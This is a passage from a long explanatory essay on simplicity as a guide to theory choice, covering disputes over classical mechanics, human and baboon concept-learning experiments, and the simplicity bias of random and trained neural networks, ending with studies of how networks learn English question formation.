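Interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on what exists. But philosophers have also argued about which of two formulations of classical mechanics is simpler, even though both describe the same particles and motions.

Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The Lagrangian formulation describes its state by position x and velocity v, and derives the motion from the function L = ½mv² − ½kx². The result is one equation about acceleration:

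$$m\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx$$

In the Hamiltonian formulation, momentum p takes the place of velocity, and the function is the total energy, H = p²/2m + ½kx². This gives two equations about rates of change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -kx$$

One formulation has fewer equations, and the other has equations of a simpler type. The short rule p = mv converts each into the other, so their description lengths can differ only slightly.

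In *The "Structure" of Physics* (2009), the philosopher Jill North compared the geometry of the two spaces of states instead. As North sees it, the Lagrangian space comes with a measure of distance, which derives from kinetic energy. The Hamiltonian space comes with a symplectic structure, which for a single particle on a line is just a measure of area in the plane of x and p. Distances determine areas, but the reverse isn't true, because doubling every position and halving every momentum keeps all areas the same and changes most distances. North concluded that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure. She held that physicists should not attribute more structure to the world than their theory needs, so she took the Hamiltonian geometry to be the better guide to what the world is like.

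Erik Curiel reached the opposite conclusion in a 2014 paper, *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*. In every classical system, velocity is the rate of change of position. The geometry of the Lagrangian space includes this link, while the Hamiltonian space treats position and momentum more nearly as equals, so the link depends on the particular Hamiltonian function H. Curiel argued that classical systems have exactly the geometry of the Lagrangian formulation. On this view, having less structure is no advantage if the missing structure is common to all classical systems.

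Thomas Barrett questioned the ranking itself in *On the Structure of Classical Mechanics* (2015). Two structures can be compared by the transformations that preserve them. If every transformation that preserves the first also preserves the second, but not the other way round, the first has more structure. Stretching positions and shrinking momenta by the same factor preserves the symplectic structure but not distances. Exchanging two particles' positions but not their momenta preserves distances, as usually measured in the space of states, but changes the symplectic structure, which pairs each position with its own momentum. Neither structure contains the other by this test, so a preference for less structure doesn't favor either one.

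### Four things to minimise

*An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) separates ontological simplicity, which means less stuff and fewer types of it, from the simplicity of a theory's workings. The disputes above require finer distinctions. A physicist can try to minimise the length of the laws as written, the number of things in the world, the number of kinds of thing, or the mathematical structure that the theory attributes to the world. The table shows which theory is simplest by each measure. It assumes that the wave function is real and ignores the information needed to locate the observer.

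| Measure | Collapse or many-worlds | Many-worlds or Bohmian | Hamiltonian or Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the laws | Many-worlds | Many-worlds | Nearly equal |
| Number of things | Collapse | Bohmian, if empty branches don't count | Equal |
| Kinds of thing | Equal | Many-worlds | Equal |
| Mathematical structure | Equal, since both use the same space of wave functions | Many-worlds, which needs no special role for positions | Disputed |

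Simplicity priors of the form 2<sup>−K</sup> use only the first row. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues that this is the wrong row, because people who prefer simple theories care about what a theory claims exists and how uniform its laws are, and the length of its text is at best a rough guide to that. The essay proposes giving each basic ontology equal probability, then dividing that probability among the specific hypotheses the ontology allows. If one ontology allows 10 hypotheses and another allows 1,000, each hypothesis gets 1/20 under the first and 1/2,000 under the second. Without any measure of length, a hypothesis from the more restrictive ontology starts with odds of 100 to 1 over one from the other.

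But the odds depend on where one ontology ends and the next begins. The author asks whether Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy are two ontologies or two versions of a single ontology in which planets move along circles. If the 10 hypotheses and the 1,000 belong to the same ontology, each hypothesis gets a probability of 1/1,010 and the advantage disappears. The author expects reasonable ways of drawing the line to agree well enough to be useful, but admits not having thought about it much.

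A reader of the essay doubted that the two approaches are really different. One can build a universal machine that takes a starting state and a law of change as input, so that hypotheses with simple causal stories get short programs. The same should work for any other ontology that can support computation. Choosing an ontological measure would then be another way to choose a reference machine.

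## Experiments on simplicity in human and animal learning

Psychologists can infer which rules people find simple, and whether different people find the same rules simple, from the errors people make when learning an unfamiliar rule from examples. These learners have no theory to defend, whereas physicists disagree about how to measure simplicity, and one who already prefers a theory can pick the measure that favours it.

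### Amoebas and the length of a formula

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) reports how well 215 people learned to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas varied in three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei, and each feature had two values. For each species, participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen that showed every possible amoeba, with members of the species in the top half and the rest below. They then classified the amoebas one at a time from memory.

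Feldman measured the complexity of a species by counting how many times features appear in the shortest logical formula that defines it. Features appear four times in "(large and dark) or (large and light)", but this is equivalent to "large", so a species defined this way has a complexity of 1. "(Large and dark) or (small and light)" has no shorter equivalent, so the species it defines has a complexity of 4.

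If there are three features and four of the eight amoebas belong to the species, every rule is a variant of one of six types. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961 that type I is the easiest for people to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally difficult, and finally type VI. The table gives an example of each type, and its last column gives the recalculated shortest formulas.

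| Type | Members of the species | Complexity according to Feldman | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small | 1 | 1 |
| II | Large and dark, or small and light | 4 | 4 |
| III | Round and light, or oval and small | 6 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of small, light and oval | 6 | 5 |
| V | Small but not both dark and round, or large, dark and round | 6 | 6 |
| VI | None or exactly two of large, dark and round | 10 | 10 |

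Feldman's formula lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. But he used heuristics to find the formulas, because finding the shortest one is intractable in general, and he missed shorter formulas for types III and IV. With the corrected lengths, types II and III tie at 4, although people find type II easier.

Feldman tested people on 41 types of rule for identifying a species, and accuracy fell as the rules became more complex. Together, a rule's complexity and whether the species was the smaller or larger group on the screen explained about half of the variation in accuracy. People did better when the species was the smaller group, which could explain why they learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark". Both rules mention two features and separate one combination of size and shading from the other three, but only the first makes that single combination the species. So people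 seem to share at least one bias unrelated to the length of a formula.

### Estimating the human description language

Feldman's formulas use only "and", "or" and "not". If "if and only if" is also available, type II becomes "large if and only if dark", which mentions two features. Type III still needs four mentions, so the order of these two types matches people's performance. But type VI drops from 10 mentions to 3, which would make it easier than type III, although people find it the hardest of all. The choice of logical operations thus affects complexity much as the choice of reference machine does, and people's errors are evidence about which operations they use.

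In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used this idea to estimate the language in which people measure simplicity. They asked 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Participants saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes. For each set, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. The study covered 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as exactly one blue object".

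The researchers modelled participants as Bayesian learners with a simplicity prior. Each candidate language had a set of operations, whose probabilities the researchers estimated from the data. A rule's prior probability was the product of the probabilities of the choices needed to build it. If "or" has a probability of 1/8, for example, each use adds three bits to a rule's length.

Two languages can express the same rules but predict different errors. The single operation NAND, which means "not both", can express every logical rule about features. With NAND, "not both circle and blue" takes one operation and "circle or blue" takes three. With "and", "or" and "not", they take two operations and one, respectively.

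Participants' slightly higher scores on "not both circle and blue" are poor evidence that they think in NAND, because eight of the nine combinations of shape and colour satisfy that rule. Someone who guesses "wudsy" eight times in nine will be right about 80% of the time. The same kind of guessing gives only about 51% for "circle or blue". Piantadosi and colleagues therefore compared how well each language predicted people's responses to individual objects. They fitted the model to one sequence of examples for each rule and tested it on another. The table shows the results for rules that need only logical operations on features.

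| Model | Log-likelihood below the best model | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies" and "if and only if" | 0 | 88% |
| The same without "implies" | 8 | 88% |
| Only "or" combinations of "and" phrases | 47 | 89% |
| "And", "or" and "not" | 130 | 87% |
| NAND | 519 | 84% |
| The best language without a preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, without rules | 7,338 | 55% |

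The richest language scored best, by 8 points, but it did not differ significantly from any of the next four languages, one of which has only "and", "or" and "not". Its lead over NAND was significant. Removing the preference for short rules worsened the score far more than switching to NAND did, so the data are much stronger evidence that people prefer short rules than that they use any particular language.

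Some of the 108 rules can't be written as logical combinations of an object's own features, because they depend on the other objects in the set. Across all 108, the best language added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one" to the logical operations. It beat the second-best language by 73 points, and it beat the best language limited to logical operations on an object's own features by about 2,800. Adding operations that range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made every language worse.

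These results are evidence about people's ontology as well as their predictions. "Circle or blue" and its NAND version always give the same answer, so observing only which objects are wudsy can never favor one over the other. Psychologists can also observe how people learn, and that evidence counts against NAND. It has not yet distinguished between the top few languages, which build the same rules in different ways.

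The most direct evidence that people break ties in the same way comes from their mistakes. On some of the harder rules, many participants mislabelled the same objects in the same sets. The model often made these mistakes too, because a shorter rule fitted all the examples seen so far. But a few participants found the right rule early. Because the model describes the average response, we can't use it to determine whether everyone uses the same language or different people use different ones.

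### Penalties for flexible explanations

The length of a rule depends on the language used to express it, but an explanation can also be complex because it is flexible enough to fit many different observations. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured how strongly people penalise this flexibility. Their 202 participants saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point on one of them, and had to decide which shape contained the point.

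In one version, the choice was between a single spot and a line. The ideal way to judge a shape S from data D is to average over every position θ that the hidden point could have on it:

$$P(D \mid S) = \int P(D \mid \theta)\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here w(θ) is the probability density of the point being at θ if it is on S. Suppose the two shapes are equally probable beforehand, the line is ten times as long as the standard deviation of the scatter, and there is just one dot, halfway between the spot and the middle of the line. The dot is as probable under the nearest point on the line as it is under the spot. But most of the line is much farther away, and averaging over all of it gives the dot only about a quarter of the probability it has under the spot. The odds are therefore about 4 to 1 for the spot. This preference for the simpler shape comes entirely from the likelihood, not from a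 simplicity prior.

Piasini and colleagues divided the penalty for flexibility into four parts and estimated how much weight people gave to each. A weight of 0 means that people ignored that form of flexibility, and a weight of 1 was ideal in this experiment. In a second experiment, another 201 people had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, so the ideal weights were all 0.

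| Form of flexibility | Weight when judging the source | Weight when judging the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Curvature near the best-fitting point | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Best-fitting point at the edge of the shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Overall size | 0.23 | 0.19 |

People penalised flexibility in both experiments, including the one where this could only cause errors. Random errors in seeing or choosing don't explain this, because in simulations noise in perception moved choices towards the more flexible shape, and noise in the final choice favoured neither shape.

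The researchers also trained 50 artificial neural networks on each task. The networks that learned to find the source had weights close to the ideal, and those that learned to judge distance had weights close to zero. The networks trained extensively on correct answers, while people had only instructions and a short practice session, so the comparison is not quite even. The results show that training can remove the bias from a network, but not whether extensive training would also remove it from a person.

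Participants also differed a good deal in how strongly they favoured the simpler shape, and those whose weight on the number of dimensions was further from the ideal tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.69). Two people who agree that a spot is simpler than a line can therefore disagree about which one produced a particular set of dots. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give the most weight to the kinds of complexity that are easiest to compute. People can see at a glance that a line has more dimensions than a spot, but to judge a shape's overall size they have to consider all of it. If this is right, people's biases are alike partly because their brains have similar limits.

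### Squares, people and baboons

If another species has the same bias, similar brains are a less likely explanation for it. Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, gave people and baboons the same task of finding the odd one out among six quadrilaterals. According to the Collège de France (2021), five of the shapes differed only in size and rotation, and the researchers made the sixth by moving one corner. They used 11 quadrilaterals, from very regular to irregular, and always moved the corner by the same amount.

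Regular shapes have shorter descriptions. Apart from its position, size and orientation, a square needs no numbers to describe it, while a rectangle needs one, the ratio of its sides, and an irregular quadrilateral needs four. In an online test, 605 French adults were faster and made fewer mistakes with the more regular shapes.

Baboons showed no such effect even after extensive training, according to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2021) reproduces in *Sensitivity to geometric shape*. A convolutional neural network, a type of program widely used to recognise images, predicted the baboons' behaviour well but not the humans'. A symbolic model, which described shapes by exact properties such as right angles and parallel sides, closely fitted the humans' behaviour. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues concluded that humans have intuitions of geometry that baboons lack.

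Li, Boni and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, dispute this conclusion. They reanalysed the 2021 data trial by trial and ran a new experiment in which monkeys, preschoolers and adults chose which of two shapes matched a sample. For each group, they estimated how much the symbolic model helped predict individual choices after controlling for two layers of a neural network based on the visual system.

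| Group | Task | Weight of the symbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| Himba adults (Namibia) | Odd one out | 1.06 |
| Preschoolers | Odd one out | 0.65 |
| Baboons | Odd one out | 0.62 |
| Tsimane' adults (Bolivia) | Matching | 0.51 |
| Preschoolers | Matching | 0.89 |
| Monkeys | Matching | 0.50 |

The baboons' weight is close to the preschoolers' and clearly above zero. Li and colleagues think the 2021 analysis missed this partly because it averaged over trials and individuals. They also doubt that the symbolic model detects symbols. When they adjusted the neural network's later layer to ignore rotation, the network predicted choices in the odd-one-out task nearly as well as the symbolic model did, without any list of geometric properties. When the shapes in the matching task were rotated, the monkeys' symbolic weight rose from 0.50 to 1.40. That is above the preschoolers' 0.89 for unrotated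 shapes but below their 2.32 for rotated ones.

The evidence for a continuum between monkeys and humans is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They gave each individual a position based on the weights of the symbolic model and the network's later layer, then divided the distance between the two species' centres by the spread within species. The logarithm of this ratio was 0.09, which they took as a sign of overlap because it is close to zero. But a value of zero means the centres are as far apart as individuals typically are from the centre of their own species. Two samples from one population would usually give a clearly negative value. Monkeys and humans probably use some of the same information about shapes, but they could still differ considerably in how much they use it.

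### Schooling and language

Schooling alone can't explain the human preference for regular shapes. Li and colleagues note that people perform better with regular shapes across ages, cultures and levels of schooling, and the Himba adults, who had no formal education, had the highest symbolic weight in the odd-one-out task. Language is harder to rule out as an explanation, because all the human groups have it and the monkeys do not.

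Participants in the experiment on logical rules might plausibly have acquired their shared measure of simplicity with their native language. "And", "or", "not", "all" and "some" are ordinary English words, but English has no everyday word for NAND. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that adults may have learned some of their basic operations in childhood, and their experiment included no children.

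The participants' written definitions are weak evidence that they were not simply thinking in English sentences. People who had to learn "the unique tallest" and people who had to learn "one of the tallest" both tended to write that wudsy meant "tallest", although the two rules give different answers when there is a tie. The evidence is weak because people often leave out details they know. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with speakers of languages that have different logical words, or with children who are still learning such words.

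A shared environment could have a similar effect. The networks in the dot experiment acquired almost ideal preferences for simple shapes when those preferences helped them find the right answer. People interpret noisy evidence throughout their lives, so they may have learned a similar preference for simplicity before the experiment.

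## Untrained networks as simplicity priors

The networks in the dot experiment acquired their preferences through training, but a neural network has an inductive bias even before it sees any data. Its structure and random starting weights make some input–output functions far more probable than others, so they act as a prior. Researchers can measure this prior, unlike a person's, by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function results.

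### From random weights to functions

A neural network consists of connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the total through a fixed rule called the activation function. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. The parameter–function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with that setting.

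The smallest example is a single unit with one input x, which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. Suppose we draw the weight w and the offset b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The output depends on the input only if w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in absolute value. Each condition has a probability of 1/2, so the unit copies or reverses its input with probability 1/4. The two constant functions therefore have a probability of 3/8 each and the other two 1/8 each, whereas a uniform prior would give each function 1/4.

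Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a larger network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. A ReLU unit leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output digits, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. A uniform prior would give each one a probability of 2<sup>−128</sup>, so the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about one in 7 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

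Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion sets of weights, and some functions came up repeatedly. The frequencies closely followed a version of Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2<sup>128</sup>. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, which is more than 10<sup>36</sup> times its share under a uniform prior. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, because functions much rarer than one in ten billion hardly ever appear in a sample of that size.

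The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression. It is the number of pieces needed to build the list of 128 digits in order, when each piece can copy earlier digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it because Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute.

There is a general reason to expect common functions to be simple. A program that contains a description of the network can work out how often random weights produce each function, and then give shorter codes to the more probable ones. So if the network itself has a short description, every function that it often produces has one too. Valle Pérez and colleagues write this as

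$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where K̃(f) is an estimate of the complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a network has any bias, since a network that produced every function equally often would satisfy it as well. It only says that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones are simple.

This prior concerns predictions, not ontology. Many weight settings compute the same function. For instance, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the output. A function's prior probability is the total probability of all the settings that compute it, just as the Solomonoff prior sums over all the programs that print the same sequence.

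### Weakening the bias

A network biased toward simple functions might predict well for some other reason, so testing whether the bias matters requires changing it and measuring the effect on predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the size of the network's starting weights. This size barely affects the bias of a ReLU network, so they used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Large starting weights make a deep tanh network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its bias toward simple functions becomes weaker.

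The single unit shows a similar effect. If w varies eight times as widely as b, w has the larger magnitude about 92% of the time. The two constant functions then each have probability of about 0.27 and the other two about 0.23 each, which is close to uniform.

Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They drew 100 million sets of weights from bell curves whose standard deviation ranged from 1 to 8. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. On simple targets, networks with small starting weights made far fewer errors than those with large ones. On very complex targets, both did badly. The function that the small-weight networks found most often was typically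 simpler than the target, while the large-weight networks typically found functions more complex than the target.

The large-weight networks still had a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. But there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If each has a probability proportional to 2<sup>−αK</sup>, then their total probability is proportional to

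$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. When α is 0.8, a complexity of 100 is about 65,000 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as probable as a complexity of 20. The small-weight networks were close to the α = 1 case, and the large-weight networks strongly favoured complex functions overall.

In one comparison, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 100 of the 128 combinations and took 10,000 samples of the functions the networks learned. The small-weight networks found only functions with a complexity of about 70 or less, while the large-weight networks found only functions with a complexity of about 70 or more. Both kinds of network had the same structure and the same kind of data, and both preferred simple functions to some degree, but they broke the tie differently.

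The researchers saw the same pattern in networks that classify images. Larger starting weights and more layers made tanh networks less accurate on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers could not calculate how well each function fits the data for networks this large, so the evidence that the same mechanism is at work is indirect.

### Whether different networks share a prior

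The size of the starting weights is only one of many choices that affect the prior. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues examined others and found that most settings of an untrained network's weights give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but depends on the network's architecture. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, credit them with discovering that activation functions and the weights that rescale signals between layers can strengthen or weaken the preference for simplicity. In a 2024 position paper, Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that even language models with random weights tend to produce sequences of low complexity.

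Later work suggests adjusting the strength of this preference to suit the task and what engineers want from the network. In a follow-up to *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues used a program to learn new activation functions and found that different tasks benefited from preferences of different strengths. Chang and colleagues then studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Models with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on images unlike their training data, while models with a weaker one did better on images deliberately altered to fool them.

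Comparing how strongly different networks prefer simplicity is difficult. A common method is to change an image gradually and add up how much the network's output changes, but this can make a steep straight line look more complex than a gentle curve. Chang and colleagues instead measured the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse image features to its sensitivity to fine detail. When they made the activation functions of one CLIP model smoother, which should strengthen its preference for simplicity, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. By the new measure, a transformer model scored 3.18, and two models with an older design, ResNet, scored 1.59 and 0.57. All of these models were trained, so the scores don't show how much they differed before training.

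A network can also favour an unusual set of simple functions. Suppose an engineer adds a fixed final step to a ReLU network that flips the output whenever an odd number of inputs are 1. Weights that used to give a constant 0 now give the parity function, which outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. The probability of every other function is likewise swapped with that of its flipped version. Describing the altered network takes only one more line, so the bound on P(f) still applies, but parity is now as common as the constant function used to be. This is the network version of gruesome Python. Ordinary networks don't favour parity because engineers have no reason to build one that does, not because the theorem rules it out.

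Two networks with the same design and the same prior can break a tie differently because each starts from its own random weights. Suppose two copies of the single unit have both learned that an input of 0 gives an output of 1. Two functions fit, "always 1" and "reverse the input", with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "always 1". If each copy settles on a function at random with these odds, they agree with probability (3/4)<sup>2</sup> + (1/4)<sup>2</sup>, or 62.5%, whereas two Bayesian learners who averaged over both functions would always give the same forecast. Mingard and colleagues saw networks of one type arrive at many different functions from 1,000 random starts.

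### Whether training follows the prior

A prior over untrained networks matters only if it influences what trained networks learn. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce errors on the training examples. A much slower method, guess-and-check, draws new random weights until one set fits every example. Guess-and-check follows Bayes' rule exactly, because it rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The question is therefore whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as guess-and-check would.

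Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on functions of seven binary inputs, training on 118 of the 128 input combinations, which left 1,024 functions that fit. They measured how often two variants of gradient descent found each function and compared this with a theoretical estimate of how often random sampling would find it. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, but much less well when the estimate assumed smaller starting weights. In separate tests on images, the trained weights varied far less than the theory assumed, which they took as a possible sign that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own.

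Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it has about a 12% chance of fitting 20 examples but only a 0.1% chance of fitting 64. They calculated this probability for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result matched the main trends in trained networks, for both small and large starting weights. They also cite a 2021 study by Mingard and others, which found that gradient descent and random sampling agree to a first approximation on many data sets and types of network.

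The evidence from other groups is more mixed. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict new data well occupy far more volume than those that predict badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions because most solutions are good. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein tested this by guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples. Their networks predicted worse than those trained by gradient descent. But in 2026 Entao Yang and colleagues applied a method from molecular physics to larger data sets and found that typical solutions were often as good as those from gradient descent, or better.

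Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. The smallest had 75,958 weights and therefore 2<sup>75,958</sup> possible settings, far too many to sample directly. So they used an algorithm that flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids levels of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From the strength of this avoidance, they estimated how many settings have each level of accuracy. The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

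| Data set | Training images | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

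Pakman and colleagues compared three networks on both data sets, with two forms of gradient descent. In all 12 comparisons, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, although in four it grew between 300 and 600. They conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the network's structure matters more as data accumulate.

That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage. As accuracy approaches 100%, any gap in percentage points must shrink. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST when each step of gradient descent used all the training images, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Gradient descent led by at least five percentage points in every comparison. Pakman and colleagues add that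 their networks are small and unusual, since the weights in ordinary networks can take any value.

Equal accuracy would not settle the matter either, because two networks can each get 80% of the images right and make different mistakes. The prior seems to explain much of what small networks learn, and gradient descent adds a further bias. Since engineers train nearly all networks by some form of gradient descent, networks may share this bias.

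### One compressor or a universal prior

Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring a link between untrained networks and the Solomonoff prior. The networks might approximate that prior if they favour functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity and this measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg finds their measurements interesting but doubts that the link means anything. Every prior favours short descriptions in some code, so showing that a network's prior matches one compressor only identifies a particular bias. Researchers still have to work out which kinds of data that bias suits, as they would for any other learner.

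The details of Lempel–Ziv complexity support this objection. Seven functions each copy one of the seven inputs and ignore the rest. If every weight in a layer is drawn from the same bell curve, a random network produces these functions equally often, because it treats all the inputs alike. Their Lempel–Ziv complexities differ, though, because the measure depends on the order in which the 128 input combinations are listed. With the usual binary order, the formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues use gives 21 for copying the first or last input and 28 for copying any of the others. A prior of exactly 2<sup>−K</sup> would therefore make copying the first input 128 times as probable as copying the second. Lempel–Ziv complexity thus only approximates the kind of simplicity that the network is biased toward, though closely enough to show the broad trend.

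The results for tanh networks also support Sterkenburg's argument. Sterkenburg describes the prior as insensitive to how one draws the weights. This is true of the ReLU networks, but in tanh networks, changing only the size of the weights changes the prior.

The best reply is that the explanation of why networks predict well needs only a measured preference for certain functions and data that those functions fit, not a universal prior. Sterkenburg allows that the remarks about Solomonoff may be mere "decorative prose". That phrase comes from a 2025 paper on Occam's razor by Zora Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis, who is also an author of both network studies. The finding still has content without those remarks, because Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published their complexity measure in 1976 for other purposes, and random networks could easily have failed to match it.

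Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability that a random network computes a given function also correlates with the size of the smallest logical expression for that function, and with two measures of how much its output changes when its inputs do. Expression size is close to the measure Feldman used to predict which rules people find hard to learn. Random networks and people may therefore rank many simple rules similarly, though neither study compared the two directly.

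This agreement between measures makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one compressor. But people chose all of these measures, and none comes from a gruesome machine. The measures also give different results for some functions. Parity has a very short program, since it only has to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Yet changing any single input flips the output, so parity has the maximum possible complexity under a measure based on sensitivity. Feldman's type VI, the rule that people found hardest, is parity with three features. A learner that can count might break a tie in favor of parity where an ordinary network or a person would choose something else.

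## Networks trained on data that fit two rules

Researchers can find out how a network breaks a tie between two rules by training it on data that fit both. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the idea with a learner who hears someone call a blue triangle a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object". If the learner later calls a red triangle a blick but not a blue square, the learner must have chosen "triangle".

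Experiments on networks follow the same plan. Researchers create training data that fit two rules and train a network until it does well on new examples of the same kind. Then they test it on examples for which the rules give different answers. The network is never trained on these examples, so its answers show which rule it learned from data that fit both. At least four things can influence the choice: the network's architecture (the design of its units and connections), its random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights), the rest of its training data and the length of its training.

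### Questions about zebras

English speakers turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. A word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary (helping verb) in the sentence, produces this question. So does a structure rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first auxiliary is "don't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "do". The word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", and the structure rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Only the second is correct English. The first word of a network's question is enough to tell which rule it used.

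The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that separate these rules, yet all learners of English acquire the structure rule. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on structure. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks have this bias. They used three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory after each. The simple recurrent network (SRN) is the most basic, and the GRU and the LSTM add gates that control what the memory keeps.

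Some networks also had attention, which lets a network use its stored record of every input word while it produces its answer. Attention by position selects records without using their contents, while attention by content compares the records before selecting. The researchers trained each combination with 100 random seeds. The table gives the median percentage of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, as the structure rule requires.

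| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs with attention by position learned opposite rules, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. Part of the reason seems to be that a GRU's memory values stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit. An LSTM can therefore count words more easily, which may make a rule about word order easier to learn. The limit has no obvious connection with grammar, but when McCoy and colleagues imposed it on the LSTM, the LSTM's score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing it from the GRU lowered that network's score from 78% to 54%.

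Scores varied widely around the medians from seed to seed. Among SRNs with attention by content, they ranged from 17% to 90%, so two networks with the same design and training sentences could learn opposite rules. The seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

A second task tested whether any network had a general bias towards sentence structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject, giving "swims", but a network that matches it to the nearest noun writes "swim". Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. Every recurrent network that learned the task followed the nearest-noun rule, and the highest median score for the structure rule was 4%. The GRU that had scored 78% on questions scored 0%, so its success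 there did not come from a general bias towards structure.

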